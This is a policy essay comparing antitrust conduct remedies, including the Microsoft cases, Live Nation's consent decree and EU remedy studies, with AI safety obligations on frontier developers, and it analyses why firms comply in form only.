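# Designing AI Safety Obligations That Resist Minimal or Bad-Faith Compliance

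## Conduct orders, AI safety duties and compliance in form only

Courts and competition authorities often tell a powerful firm how to behave instead of breaking it up. The firm decides how to carry out the order, and some firms have used that freedom to follow an order's wording while defeating its purpose. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have similar duties. They must test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety policies and report accidents, often under terms they wrote themselves. These duties may lose their effect in the same way.

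An early example comes from antitrust law. In December 1997 a US federal judge ordered Microsoft to stop requiring computer makers that installed Windows 95 to install its browser, Internet Explorer, as well. Microsoft then offered manufacturers three options: the current Windows with the browser, a version about two years old without it, or the current version with every browser file removed, which would not start. Neither browser-free version was commercially viable. Microsoft argued that the order, read literally, required this. The government asked the judge to hold the company in contempt. The two sides settled the contempt dispute in January 1998, when Microsoft agreed to let manufacturers hide the browser, and an appeals court later threw out the order.

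### The legal vocabulary

The 1997 order was a behavioral, or conduct, remedy, meaning an order or settlement that tells a firm how to act but leaves its ownership and incentives unchanged. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns or controls, usually by making it sell a business. *Remedies and Commitments in Abuse Cases* (2022), a paper for the OECD by the two federal agencies that enforce US competition law, the FTC and the Department of Justice, describes both types. Its oldest structural example is Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court allowed the government to break into 34 companies in 1911. The 2002 settlement of a later, larger Microsoft case was behavioral. It required Microsoft to license Windows to computer makers on uniform terms and open its communications protocols to other firms. A settlement can also combine both types, as in 1982, when the one that broke up the telephone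 company AT&T separated long-distance from local service and included conduct terms against discrimination between carriers at the local level.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It may follow a trial or a settlement. In a consent decree, the government and the firm agree on terms and a court enters them as an order, so a firm that breaks the agreement also disobeys the court. The AT&T and 2002 Microsoft settlements were both consent decrees. According to the FTC and US Department of Justice, an injunction can cover the proven offence and similar conduct that would achieve the same ends. This broader reach is important when a firm looks for another way to achieve those ends.

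A firm that disobeys a court's order risks being held in civil contempt, with sanctions meant to compel obedience or compensate for the breach. US courts can find contempt without proof that the firm meant to disobey, but the order must be clear. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court restated the traditional test, under which a court may find contempt where there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct. A firm's unreasonable belief that it was complying is ordinarily no excuse. A plausible alternative reading of the order is a defence, however, which gives the firm's lawyers a strong reason to look for one.

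Judges cannot supervise a company from day to day, so an order may also provide for a monitor, an outside person or body that checks whether the firm complies. In EU cases, the monitor is usually called a monitoring trustee. Courts have sometimes decided that supervision would not work. The FTC and US Department of Justice cite *Corn Products* (1916) and *Grinnell* (1966), in which judges chose break-ups partly because an injunction would have been difficult to police over the years.

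### Minimum, ambiguity, bad faith and breach

People who accuse a company of dodging a duty may mean any of four things, each requiring different evidence. Suppose a law requires a developer to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release, so that the developer finds any hazards it can before the public is exposed to them.

| Conduct | What the developer does | What evidence would show it |
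|---|---|---|
| Doing the minimum | Runs the tests that the law names and no others | The law's text and the test records |
| Exploiting an ambiguity | Decides that an upgraded model is not a "new" one and skips the tests | Two defensible readings of "new", and the developer's choice of the cheaper |
| Bad-faith compliance | Adopts the same reading because managers want to keep the tests from finding a hazard | Internal messages, rejected options, testimony about why the developer chose it |
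| Open breach | Releases a model that is new on any reading, untested | The law's text and the release date; motive is irrelevant |

Doing the minimum is lawful, and if it achieves little, the fault usually lies with whoever drafted the duty. Compliance in form only is the broader term for conduct that fits a defensible reading of a duty's words but defeats its purpose, whatever the motive. Exploiting an ambiguity counts if it has that effect, as does doing the bare minimum under a duty that requires very little, such as running a legally required test that stopped being informative two generations of models ago. Bad-faith compliance is the narrower charge that a firm acted as it did in order to defeat the duty's purpose, and it requires evidence of intent.

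The main evidence for distinguishing an open breach from an exploited ambiguity is how a reasonable reader would understand the duty's wording, what the drafters said at the time, and how other firms under the same duty read it. When the firm first stated its reading also helps. A developer that published its definition of "new model" in advance, or asked the regulator about it, is in a better position than one that produced the definition after a complaint.

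Bad faith is much harder to prove because the evidence is in the firm's own files, which outsiders rarely see unless a court compels disclosure or an employee comes forward. A bad outcome proves little, since a duty can fail because managers sabotaged it, because engineers made an honest mistake, or because the duty itself was poor. As the terms are used here, the Microsoft episode was compliance in form only. The manufacturers gained no usable choice, and Microsoft knew that the stripped version would not start. No court decided whether it was also bad faith. The appeals ruling gives some support to Microsoft's complaint about the order, but little to its decision to respond with software that did not run.

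Most accusations against AI developers rest on public documents. These can establish that a developer breached an obligation or read it narrowly, but they are seldom reliable evidence of motive.

### The AI duties, from weakest to strongest in law

Companies' own safety frameworks have the least legal force. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known. On its own, each binds only the company that wrote it, and all three companies have since revised theirs.

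AI companies have also made safety pledges to governments. In 2023 the Biden administration collected voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). That announcement is now in an archive of the former administration's website, and no agency ever received a specific power to enforce the pledges. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments that went further on paper. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

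Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judged the frameworks and both sets of pledges together against six requirements from political theory, such as accountability and resilience, and rated them "failing" on four. The companies define what safety means, run the tests and interpret the results, and no outside body can demand a justification. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost also credits the companies with building more safety infrastructure than any law required. Rost concedes that the weakness may come from the voluntary design as much as from the difficulty of overseeing very capable models.

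Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page, deliberately light document that calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". President Trump called it "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Tom Wheeler objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

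The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House said that the signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. On board oversight, the statement carried by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by that January date, so a company that tries but misses the date has still kept its commitment. As of 6 December the pledges were still voluntary, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the auditors had no deadline for finishing their work.

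Three American states have moved from relying on AI developers' pledges to passing statutes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the same subjects, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

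SB 53 makes a company's own policy legally binding, but the company still writes the policy. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a deliberate exchange in which the state trusts developers to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to check. The law does not let California block a release. The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model is unenforceable, but it is stricter than SB 53 unless a developer has written such a promise into its framework.

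The EU AI Act has the greatest legal force. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties began to apply in August 2025, though models already on the market were given two more years. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce the duties with fines from August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can comply. A provider that declines to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

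### The comparison with antitrust

Conduct orders and AI safety duties both require a firm that knows more than its regulator to act against its commercial interest, and both let the firm decide how. If the two are similar enough, the long record of conduct orders is evidence about which AI safety duties will work.

AI safety duties strongly resemble conduct orders in how much of the relevant information the regulated company holds. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, starts from the premise that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. President Trump put it more bluntly when the companies signed the Accord, telling reporters that it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models, as Duball reported. The regulated company also has similar control, because the developer chooses most of the tests and thresholds in arrangements ranging from the company frameworks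 to SB 53.

The comparison between antitrust orders and AI safety duties is more doubtful on commercial interest. An antitrust order usually targets the conduct that made the firm its money, so obeying directly reduces its profits. Safety work also takes money and time, and Rost argues that rivals can undercut a developer that spends on it. But a developer has its own reasons to avoid a disaster, including keeping its customers and limiting its legal liability. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the companies' case at the White House, where Basu quotes him as saying that "Safety is how trust is earned". Huang has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair, and a monopolist ordered to help its competitors has no closely comparable reason to comply.

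A conduct order also normally names one firm, after a court has found an offence or a government has alleged one, while AI duties cover a whole group of companies before most of the feared harm has happened. Success is harder to see in AI, too. An antitrust authority can look at prices or at whether rivals have entered the market, whereas safety tests, as Rost points out, can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. This probably makes compliance in form only easier in AI than in antitrust, because a hollow test and a thorough one may both find no dangerous capability.

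If the comparison holds, developers will meet their deadlines, publish their documents and make their appointments, but they will read their duties narrowly where a broad reading would delay a profitable release. A developer that held back such a model because its framework required it, while competitors went ahead, would be evidence against this prediction. Rost reports that several companies have delayed or restricted releases after internal tests, which is at least partial evidence of this kind.

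## The record of behavioral antitrust remedies

The most direct evidence on how often conduct orders work comes from a study of the European Commission's own record, which the Commission published in February 2025. *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues, 2025) catalogues all 108 of the Commission's non-cartel decisions from 2003 to 2022 and examines twelve cases closely. It assesses separately whether each firm carried out its remedy and whether the remedy achieved its aim.

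### Implemented and effective in the EU

Article 7 of the EU's main antitrust enforcement regulation lets the Commission find that a firm broke the law and impose a remedy, while Article 9 lets it accept commitments the firm offers and make them binding without finding an infringement. Of the 108 decisions, 57 were made under Article 7 and 51 under Article 9. *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?*, a Wolters Kluwer piece by some of the study's researchers, reports that about 80% of the Article 7 decisions only ordered the firm to stop, which left few with a further remedy to assess. The researchers excluded these stop orders, along with decisions that the EU courts had annulled or were still reviewing, such as the ones against Google over Android and shopping search. From the rest they chose the most important cases, using measures such as the length of the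 decision and the number of downloads. The sample therefore favours big cases and leaves out several that the firm was still fighting.

The researchers counted a remedy as implemented if the firm formally complied with it, and as effective if it achieved the objective the Commission set in its decision. They judged both from documents, public sources and interviews with Commission staff, the firms and other companies in the market. The ratings are informed opinions and do not rest on fixed thresholds for prices or market shares. The twelve cases produced thirteen pairs of ratings because the Microsoft case had two remedies. A presentation by one of the researchers, Arenas (2025), *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, lists all thirteen.

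| Case and year of decision | Remedy | Implemented | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004 | Behavioral: untie a product from Windows | Fully | No |
| Microsoft, 2004 | Behavioral: give rivals technical information | Partly | Partly |
| Mastercard, 2007 | Behavioral: price cap | No | No |
| Rambus, 2009 | Behavioral: price cap | Fully | Partly |
| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia, 2010 | Mixed: release airport slots | Partly | Partly |
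| ENI, 2010 | Structural: sell assets | Fully | Partly |
| E-books, 2012 | Behavioral: change contracts | Fully | Partly |
| Deutsche Bahn, 2013 | Mixed: open infrastructure, separate operations | Fully | Fully |
| Motorola, 2014 | Behavioral: remove contract clauses | Fully | Fully |
| ARA, 2016 | Structural: sell assets | Fully | Fully |
| AB InBev, 2019 | Behavioral: multi-language labels | Fully | Fully |
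| Broadcom, 2020 | Behavioral: remove contract clauses | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Aspen, 2021 | Behavioral: price cap | Fully | Fully |

Excluding Broadcom, firms fully implemented nine of the twelve remedies, but only five remedies fully achieved their aim. Wolters Kluwer's *Fixing the fix?*, a commentary on the study, describes one case, evidently Broadcom, in which the firm formally complied but the researchers could not verify the extent or effect of its compliance. There was no monitoring trustee, and the main companies in the market declined to comment.

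Three of the eight purely behavioral remedies were fully effective, compared with two of the four others. One more success among the behavioral remedies would have made the shares equal. The two groups had the same implementation rate, at six of eight and three of four. The study's abstract describes purely behavioral remedies as the least likely to be fully implemented as well as fully effective, but the two mixed remedies had the lowest implementation rate. *Fixing the fix?* calls behavioral remedies the "main culprits" and structural ones generally effective, which is a lot to conclude from two structural cases, one of them only partly effective.

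The gap between the two measures is better evidence. Four of the nine fully implemented remedies fell short of their aim, and an authority that checked only for compliance would have recorded all four as successes. The Microsoft remedy is the clearest example. The Commission ordered the company to offer a version of Windows without its media player, so that rival players could compete. Microsoft did so, at the same price as the full version, and hardly anyone bought it. This version worked, unlike the browser-free Windows of 1997, and the order had not required a lower price.

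Compliance in form only would appear in this gap, but so would other failures. Rambus, which licenses patents on memory chips, obeyed a cap on its royalties, but the cap came after the market had adapted to its earlier prices, so prices fell less than expected, whatever Rambus intended. Compliance in form only can also be the reason a remedy is rated as partly implemented. Microsoft's first technical documents for rivals were incomplete and unusable, according to *Fixing the fix?*, and it complied meaningfully only after years of litigation.

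Most public evidence about AI safety duties shows only whether developers carried them out. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, and a state agency can check whether an incident report arrived on time. Neither check establishes whether the model is safer. In the EU sample, almost half of the remedies that were implemented still fell at least partly short of their aim.

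Firms were somewhat better at carrying out commitments they had offered themselves, under Article 9, than remedies the Commission had imposed under Article 7. They fully implemented five of the six rated commitments and four of the six imposed remedies. But only two of the commitments fully achieved their aim, compared with three of the imposed remedies. The only two remedies rated as complete failures were both imposed. Firms may be more willing to carry out their own proposals because they propose easy ones, which would be a warning for AI developers' self-written frameworks, but six cases of each kind are too few to establish this.

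The failures are also concentrated in the early cases, which the authors take as a sign that the Commission has improved. They may be right, though they rated Aspen's price cap a success while the company's obligations were still in force.

### Prices after mergers

American research has concentrated on mergers that the authorities approved with conditions. John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, collected about 50 studies of completed mergers and similar deals, which contained about 120 estimates of price changes for individual products. Most compared the price change after a merger with the change for similar products that the merger did not affect. Kwoka then used public records to identify which remedy, if any, the authorities had required. If a remedy works, the merger should not raise prices.

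Kwoka reported in *Merger Remedies* (2016) that prices rose by an average of 7.2% after the mergers studied. The rise was 7.1% where the authorities had made the companies sell assets and 16.0% where they had relied on conduct terms. These figures are weak evidence against conduct remedies because they rest on very few mergers. Vita (2018), in *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, counted six cases with divestitures and four with conduct terms, and Kwoka conceded that three of these did not belong because the underlying studies had not tested the remedy. Dropping one of the three, a microfilm merger, reduced the average for divestitures from 7.0% to 5.6%.

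Vita's more serious complaint is that Kwoka gave no standard errors, so nobody can tell whether the difference between 7% and 16% is more than noise. Kwoka also gave imprecise estimates the same weight as precise ones, and included mergers from the 1970s and others that transport regulators had handled. Kwoka replied that the usual weighting method was not feasible for studies of this kind and that some samples were too small for standard tests. Vita answered that a sample too small to test is also too small to support a sweeping conclusion, which seems right for the comparison between remedies. However, Vita had an institutional interest, because Vita and Osinski, who wrote the original critique, *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, both worked in the FTC's economics bureau, and the FTC was one of the agencies whose merger decisions Kwoka was criticising.

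The choice of mergers is a further problem, because economists tend to study those they suspect of raising prices. *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman, 2023) found an average price rise of 1.5% across a comprehensive set of US retail mergers, about a fifth of Kwoka's figure. The comparison is loose because retail is only one sector, but it suggests that Kwoka's sample contains more than its share of harmful deals. Authorities also choose remedies to suit the merger. Kwoka notes that they turn to conduct terms where there is nothing sensible to sell, as when two airlines with different networks merge. Such mergers might have raised prices more than others under any remedy.

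Kwoka also cites contrary evidence from Europe. Researchers at the University of East Anglia used the same method on 27 EU mergers and found that prices rose by only 0.6% where the Commission had required a remedy, against 5.1% where it had cleared the merger without one. Their figures show that remedies can work, but not which kind worked, because they do not separate conduct terms from divestitures.

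The FTC (2017) judged its own merger remedies much more favorably. It reviewed the 89 orders it issued between 2006 and 2012, examining 50 of them through interviews and sales data. It counted a remedy as a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years. By that standard, every sale of a complete, running business succeeded. Sales of selected assets did less well, although most succeeded. The remedies for vertical mergers, between companies at different stages of the same supply chain, also succeeded. These remedies are usually conduct terms, such as barriers that stop one division from seeing another's confidential data, so their success is evidence for behavioral remedies, but it comes from only a handful of cases.

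The news service MLex wrote in *FTC merger remedies study provokes plenty of debate* (2017) that the result "surely surprised no one". The FTC was judging its own work, and its measure of success was more lenient than Kwoka's, because market participants can be satisfied that competition has returned even if prices are a few per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. The FTC's next chair, Joseph Simons, still called a 30% failure rate for certain divestitures unacceptable.

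### Ticketmaster and Live Nation

Averages don't show how an order loses its effect over time, but one American decree has a long enough record to show it. In 2010 the Justice Department allowed Ticketmaster, the dominant ticketing company, to merge with Live Nation, a very large concert promoter. The main danger was that the merged company would refuse to bring concerts to venues that used another ticketing company.

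A ten-year consent decree barred the company from acting to "condition or threaten to condition the provision of Live Nation Entertainment Events" on a venue's choice of ticket seller. It also barred the company from retaliating against a venue that chose a competitor, by withholding shows or offering worse terms "for the purpose of punishing or disciplining" the venue. But the decree allowed the company to bundle its services in any combination and to use its business judgment, subject to the other terms. *Conduct Remedies, with 2020 Hindsight* (Kwoka, 2020) argues that this made retaliation almost impossible to identify. A contract between Ticketmaster and a venue has many terms and runs for several years, so the company could present a worse offer as ordinary bargaining.

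In December 2019 the Justice Department announced that Live Nation had repeatedly violated the decree. In a court filing the following month, the department described six episodes, the earliest in 2012, in which the company threatened to withhold concerts from venues that did not use Ticketmaster, and in many cases withheld them. The department alleged that such conduct began soon after the decree took effect and violated its "plain language". Live Nation disputed the allegations and called the six episodes isolated among some 5,000 ticketing deals.

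Live Nation argued that "Live Nation Entertainment Events" meant all of its events, so the ban did not apply if it withheld only some of them. On that reading, the company could have threatened to withhold every concert but one, leaving venues with almost no protection. No court decided whether Live Nation had openly breached the decree, as the department alleged, or whether the text was ambiguous, as the company claimed, because the department asked for a clearer decree instead of a finding of contempt. To prove contempt, it would have had to show that there was no fair ground of doubt about what the original decree meant.

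In the amended decree of 2020, Live Nation gave up its argument about "all" events. The decree added a monitor and larger fines for future violations, and extended the term by about five years. The company paid no fine for its past conduct and kept the profits. Kwoka concludes that Ticketmaster "has simply gotten away with it". The department gained clearer wording and an outside monitor without risking a loss in court, but a firm in Live Nation's position could reasonably have concluded that it had lost little by relying on a doubtful reading.

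In 2024, with the amended decree still in force, the Justice Department and a large group of states sued. According to Axios' *Live Nation and Ticketmaster lose antitrust case* (2026), the department argued that the 2010 merger itself had created an illegal monopoly. The trial opened in March 2026. A week later the department settled, and most of the states continued without it. On 15 April the jury sided with the states on every federal antitrust count. It found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had illegally monopolised large amphitheaters and made artists who wanted to play there use its promotion services. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 per ticket.

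Live Nation has asked the judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that the states did not prove economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury (Houghton, *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*, 2026). As of 24 November 2026, the judge had not ruled on its motions (Houghton, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, 2026). If the verdict stands, the states will ask for the sale of Ticketmaster at a remedies trial that could begin in February 2027. Live Nation plans to appeal, so any break-up is unlikely to take effect before 2028.

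The federal settlement, which also awaits the judge's approval, would leave the two companies together and again rely largely on conduct terms. It would extend the decree against retaliation by eight years, limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years and cap service fees at 15% at Live Nation's own amphitheaters. The Justice Department argues that it would help artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win (Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*). The argument about speed is reasonable, since appeals are likely.

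Competitors doubt that the terms would change much. AEG, a rival promoter and ticket seller, estimates that Ticketmaster would keep about 6,500 of 7,500 annual events at major venues, as ArtistDirect reported in *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026). SeatGeek, another ticket seller, testified that it had offered venues "retaliation insurance" because they feared losing Live Nation shows if they switched. Both companies would gain from a tougher remedy, but SeatGeek's offer suggests that the decree's ban on retaliation had not reassured venues.

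The jury's verdict is limited evidence about the decree because the jurors decided whether Live Nation had broken antitrust law, not whether it had obeyed the decree. Part of the verdict also concerned artists and amphitheaters, while the decree's terms on retaliation and conditional offers protected venues choosing a ticket seller. If the verdict survives, it does show that there was an illegal monopoly in ticketing 16 years after a decree meant to preserve competition there.

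### Orders that worked

Several behavioral remedies in the EU sample did achieve their aim. Aspen, a drug company that the Commission suspected of charging excessive prices, cut the prices of six cancer medicines by an average of 73%. The brewer AB InBev had used packaging to make it harder for shops to import its cheaper Dutch beer into Belgium, so the Commission ordered it to print the required product information in both French and Dutch. Motorola had to remove clauses from a patent licence.

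An outsider can check each of these duties by looking at a price list, a can or a contract. The duties also roughly fit the conditions under which Kwoka expects conduct remedies to work better, such as simple, standardised products and technology that does not change too quickly. Kwoka's conditions also include outside monitors and real separation between the parts of the firm that the order is meant to divide.

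A remedy can be easy to check and still fail. Mastercard's price cap failed on both measures, and in 2015 EU legislators regulated the fees directly. Microsoft's Windows remedy was easy to check too. Aspen's remedy probably worked better because the required act was closer to the purpose of the order. The Commission wanted cheaper medicine from Aspen, whereas a second version of Windows was useful only if computer makers and customers chose it. The study points out that when an order aims only to stop a particular practice, implementing it automatically makes it effective. Some remedies may therefore have been rated highly because they had narrower aims.

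Few AI safety duties resemble Aspen's. A developer's duty to report an accident by a deadline comes closest, because the report itself is most of what the state wants. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities is more like the Windows remedy, since a test helps only if it is good enough to find a hazard and the developer acts on the result. AI also changes far too quickly to meet Kwoka's condition that the technology change slowly.

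### Competing explanations for failure

Kwoka argues that conduct remedies are weak because they require a firm to act against its own profit, so the firm looks for a way around them. The Live Nation allegations fit this explanation, but delay, poor design and weak enforcement could produce many of the same results. Article 7 proceedings took about 45 months on average and Article 9 proceedings about 26, long enough for a market to change before any remedy began. The Windows remedy would probably have failed even if Microsoft had carried it out willingly. The Justice Department took nearly ten years to act on conduct that, by its own account, had begun soon after the 2010 decree took effect.

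The EU cases also count against the simplest version of the incentives explanation. Aspen earned less on every pack it sold at the lower price, and AB InBev made it easier for shops to avoid its higher Belgian prices, yet both complied and both remedies worked. A financial reason to resist is therefore not enough to make an order fail. The firm probably also needs room to comply in a way that loses less money, and a price cap on a named medicine leaves little. ENI sold the assets and its remedy was still only partly effective, which suggests that changing what a firm owns is not always enough for a remedy to succeed.

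Isolating the effect of incentives would require comparing similar firms under the same order, some with a reason to resist it and others without. No study here does this. Even the effect of a single remedy is hard to measure. In Article 7 cases, according to the study, it is difficult to separate the remedy's effect from the effect the accompanying order to stop would have had alone.

The studies provide even less evidence of bad faith. The EU researchers rated what firms did and what followed, and Kwoka measured prices, but neither method shows why managers chose one way of complying over another. The Justice Department's account of the six episodes, if accurate, shows how Live Nation treated those venues. It does not show whether managers believed their reading of the decree or adopted it only once they needed a defence.

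## Why firms comply in form only

A firm may follow a duty's words but defeat its purpose for any of four reasons: the duty leaves the firm's profit motive in place, the firm knows more than the enforcer, no drafter can foresee every action, and delay is profitable. Kwoka and Moss discuss all four in *Behavioral Merger Remedies*, a 2011 paper for the American Antitrust Institute, though they say least about delay. They were making a prediction, since the Justice Department had just approved three large mergers, including Ticketmaster's, on conditions about the firms' conduct, and they acknowledge that there was no evidence yet on how well those conditions worked. Kwoka had also been a consultant to the states in the Ticketmaster case.

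### Profit and information

A structural remedy relies on the profit motive, because the new owner of a divested business competes to make money. A conduct order works against that motive, because the firm has to "leave money on the table", in Kwoka and Moss's phrase, for as long as the order lasts. Some firms fight this openly, as the local telephone companies created by the AT&T break-up did when they spent years trying to relax the decree's limits on the businesses they could enter.

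A firm can also obey an order exactly and keep the profit. Pittman (2020), in *An Economist’s Thoughts on Behavioral Remedies in Merger Enforcement*, considers an order to supply competitors at the price the firm charges its own divisions. The firm can respond by raising that internal price. This costs the firm as a whole very little, because one of its divisions is paying another, but competitors pay more. The Federal Communications Commission recognised this danger when it reviewed the merger of Comcast, a cable company, with the broadcaster and film studio NBCUniversal.

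The enforcer struggles to catch such moves because it does not see managers make them. Kwoka and Moss compare the problem with electricity regulation. Most organised electricity markets forbid generators to withhold supply to push up prices during a shortage, but an outsider often cannot tell strategic withholding from a plant that is down for ordinary reasons, so the regulator ends up deferring to the company's explanation. Antitrust agencies depend heavily on complaints from customers and competitors, who may keep quiet because they still have to do business with the firm. The agency's lawyers also have little to gain from checking compliance, since it rarely advances their careers, whereas a firm may gain a great deal by escaping a decree's harsher terms. Pittman, who works for the Justice Department, adds that merging firms probably know how little the agencies can monitor and propose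 terms accordingly.

An enforcer that cannot see everything tends to check what it can measure, which can draw effort away from what it doesn't check. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid according to test scores. The pay makes them work harder, but they may teach the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

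In the formal version, an agent divides effort between a task that nobody can measure, *t*₁, and one that the employer can measure, *t*₂. The burden on the agent depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance on the second task, but the job is worth nothing to the employer if *t*₁ is zero. Any bonus rewards effort on the second task but not the first, so the agent moves all effort to *t*₂ and the value of the job falls to zero. The employer therefore does best with no bonus. A flat wage works in the model because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work willingly without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

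A fine for filing a safety report late acts like a bonus for filing on time. If the same specialists write the reports and test the models, and the state can judge only the reports, the fine leads them to put less effort into testing. The effect grows the more the two tasks compete. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding a measurable task does more good if work on it makes the unmeasured task easier, as it might if writing up a test forced engineers to run it properly. They also find that an employer should give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, which suggests separating the staff who test models from those who handle the filings.

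### What the text leaves out

Even an enforcer with full access to the firm would have to work from a text written in advance. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves out things that later turn out to matter. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, his published Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) asks who decides about the missing things. It is usually whoever owns the asset in question.

Hart imagines a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The contract cannot list every possible impurity. Ten years later the one that matters is ash, and high-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The contract may allow the mine to supply it. Private prisons are a real example. Government contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and much else in detail, but they specify too little about the quality of guards and the use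 of force. A company can save money by hiring unqualified guards, and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent. In both examples the supplier saves money by doing something the contract permits, and someone else bears the loss of quality.

Hart's solution to incomplete contracts is ownership. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order low-ash coal. A conduct order does not change ownership, so the firm keeps the right to decide everything the order omits. Likewise, if a safety law requires tests but does not say how hard the testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability, the frontier developer decides how hard they try. Hart concedes that economists still have no widely agreed theory of incomplete contracts, but the basic point that owners decide whatever a contract omits does not depend on the disputed models.

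Cosnita-Langlais (2020) points out in *Remedies* that an agency would have to list all the circumstances relevant to the conduct it fears in order to close every gap. Drafters often use general words instead, but these are open to interpretation. The Comcast decree required the merged company to supply programmes to online distributors on terms "economically equivalent" to those it gave cable and satellite companies, defined as terms that in the aggregate reasonably approximate the others after allowing for differences in advertising revenue and other factors. Honest accountants could disagree about whether a given set of terms meets that definition. Kwoka and Moss warn that even a monopoly price might pass as "commercially reasonable", another phrase common in such orders. Better drafting can reduce the trade-off between gaps and vagueness, but probably cannot remove it.

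### Delay and the price of evasion

Every dispute about what an order means takes time, and the firm usually earns money in the meantime. Kwoka and Moss expected the arbitration procedures in the Comcast decree, and in a similar decree for Google, to delay the benefits of both. The judge in the Comcast case was worried enough to record the government's admission at a hearing that "we can't enforce this decree". As time passes, the agency may also get a new head who takes a different view of the order or has less money to enforce it.

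The incentive to evade can be written as a simple inequality. Let *G* be the extra profit a firm makes by evading a duty instead of obeying it, *p* the chance that it suffers a sanction, and *F* the size of the sanction. The expected profit from evasion is *G* − *p* × *F*, so evasion pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

To deter the firm, the sanction *F* must exceed the gain from evasion *G* divided by *p*, the probability that the sanction is imposed. A sanction equal to the gain deters evasion only if it is certain to be imposed.

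Delay increases *G*, the gain from evasion. If evasion earns *g* a week and a ruling takes *T* weeks, then *G* = *g* × *T*. Suppose a firm gains $10 million a week, the ruling takes 120 weeks, and the chance of a sanction is 0.5. The firm gains $1.2 billion, so the sanction would have to exceed $2.4 billion to make evasion unprofitable. A ruling after 60 weeks would halve that threshold, while cutting the chance of a sanction to 0.25 would double it. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is less than this firm would gain in a day.

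A chance of 0.5 is not especially low, because someone has to detect the evasion, a court has to find a breach, and the court has to impose the full sanction. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is about 51%. The firm's private knowledge makes detection less likely, and vague text makes a finding of breach less likely, particularly in contempt cases, where a fair ground of doubt about the order's meaning protects the firm. Live Nation paid no fine for its conduct under the original 2010 decree, so *F* was zero and any gain would have been enough to make evasion worthwhile.

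The calculation also understates some gains. Customers who moved to the firm during the 120 weeks may stay after it loses, and competitors that closed will not reopen. Legal fees and the cost of the evasion reduce the firm's net gain.

### Motives outside the calculation

The inequality models a firm as a single decision-maker that weighs only money and the sanction. Real firms also worry about their reputation and about losing good staff. Some work in a legal culture where in-house lawyers expect to follow the spirit of an order, and some managers believe in the duty.

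Reputation gives a firm a reason to meet its obligations only if customers can see whether it does. Hart argues that competition can discipline private schools and hospitals because people notice poor quality and go elsewhere, but that such competition is hard to imagine among prisons. AI developers are somewhere in between, because customers notice when a model gives bad answers, but few can tell how carefully its developer tested whether it could help someone build biological weapons.

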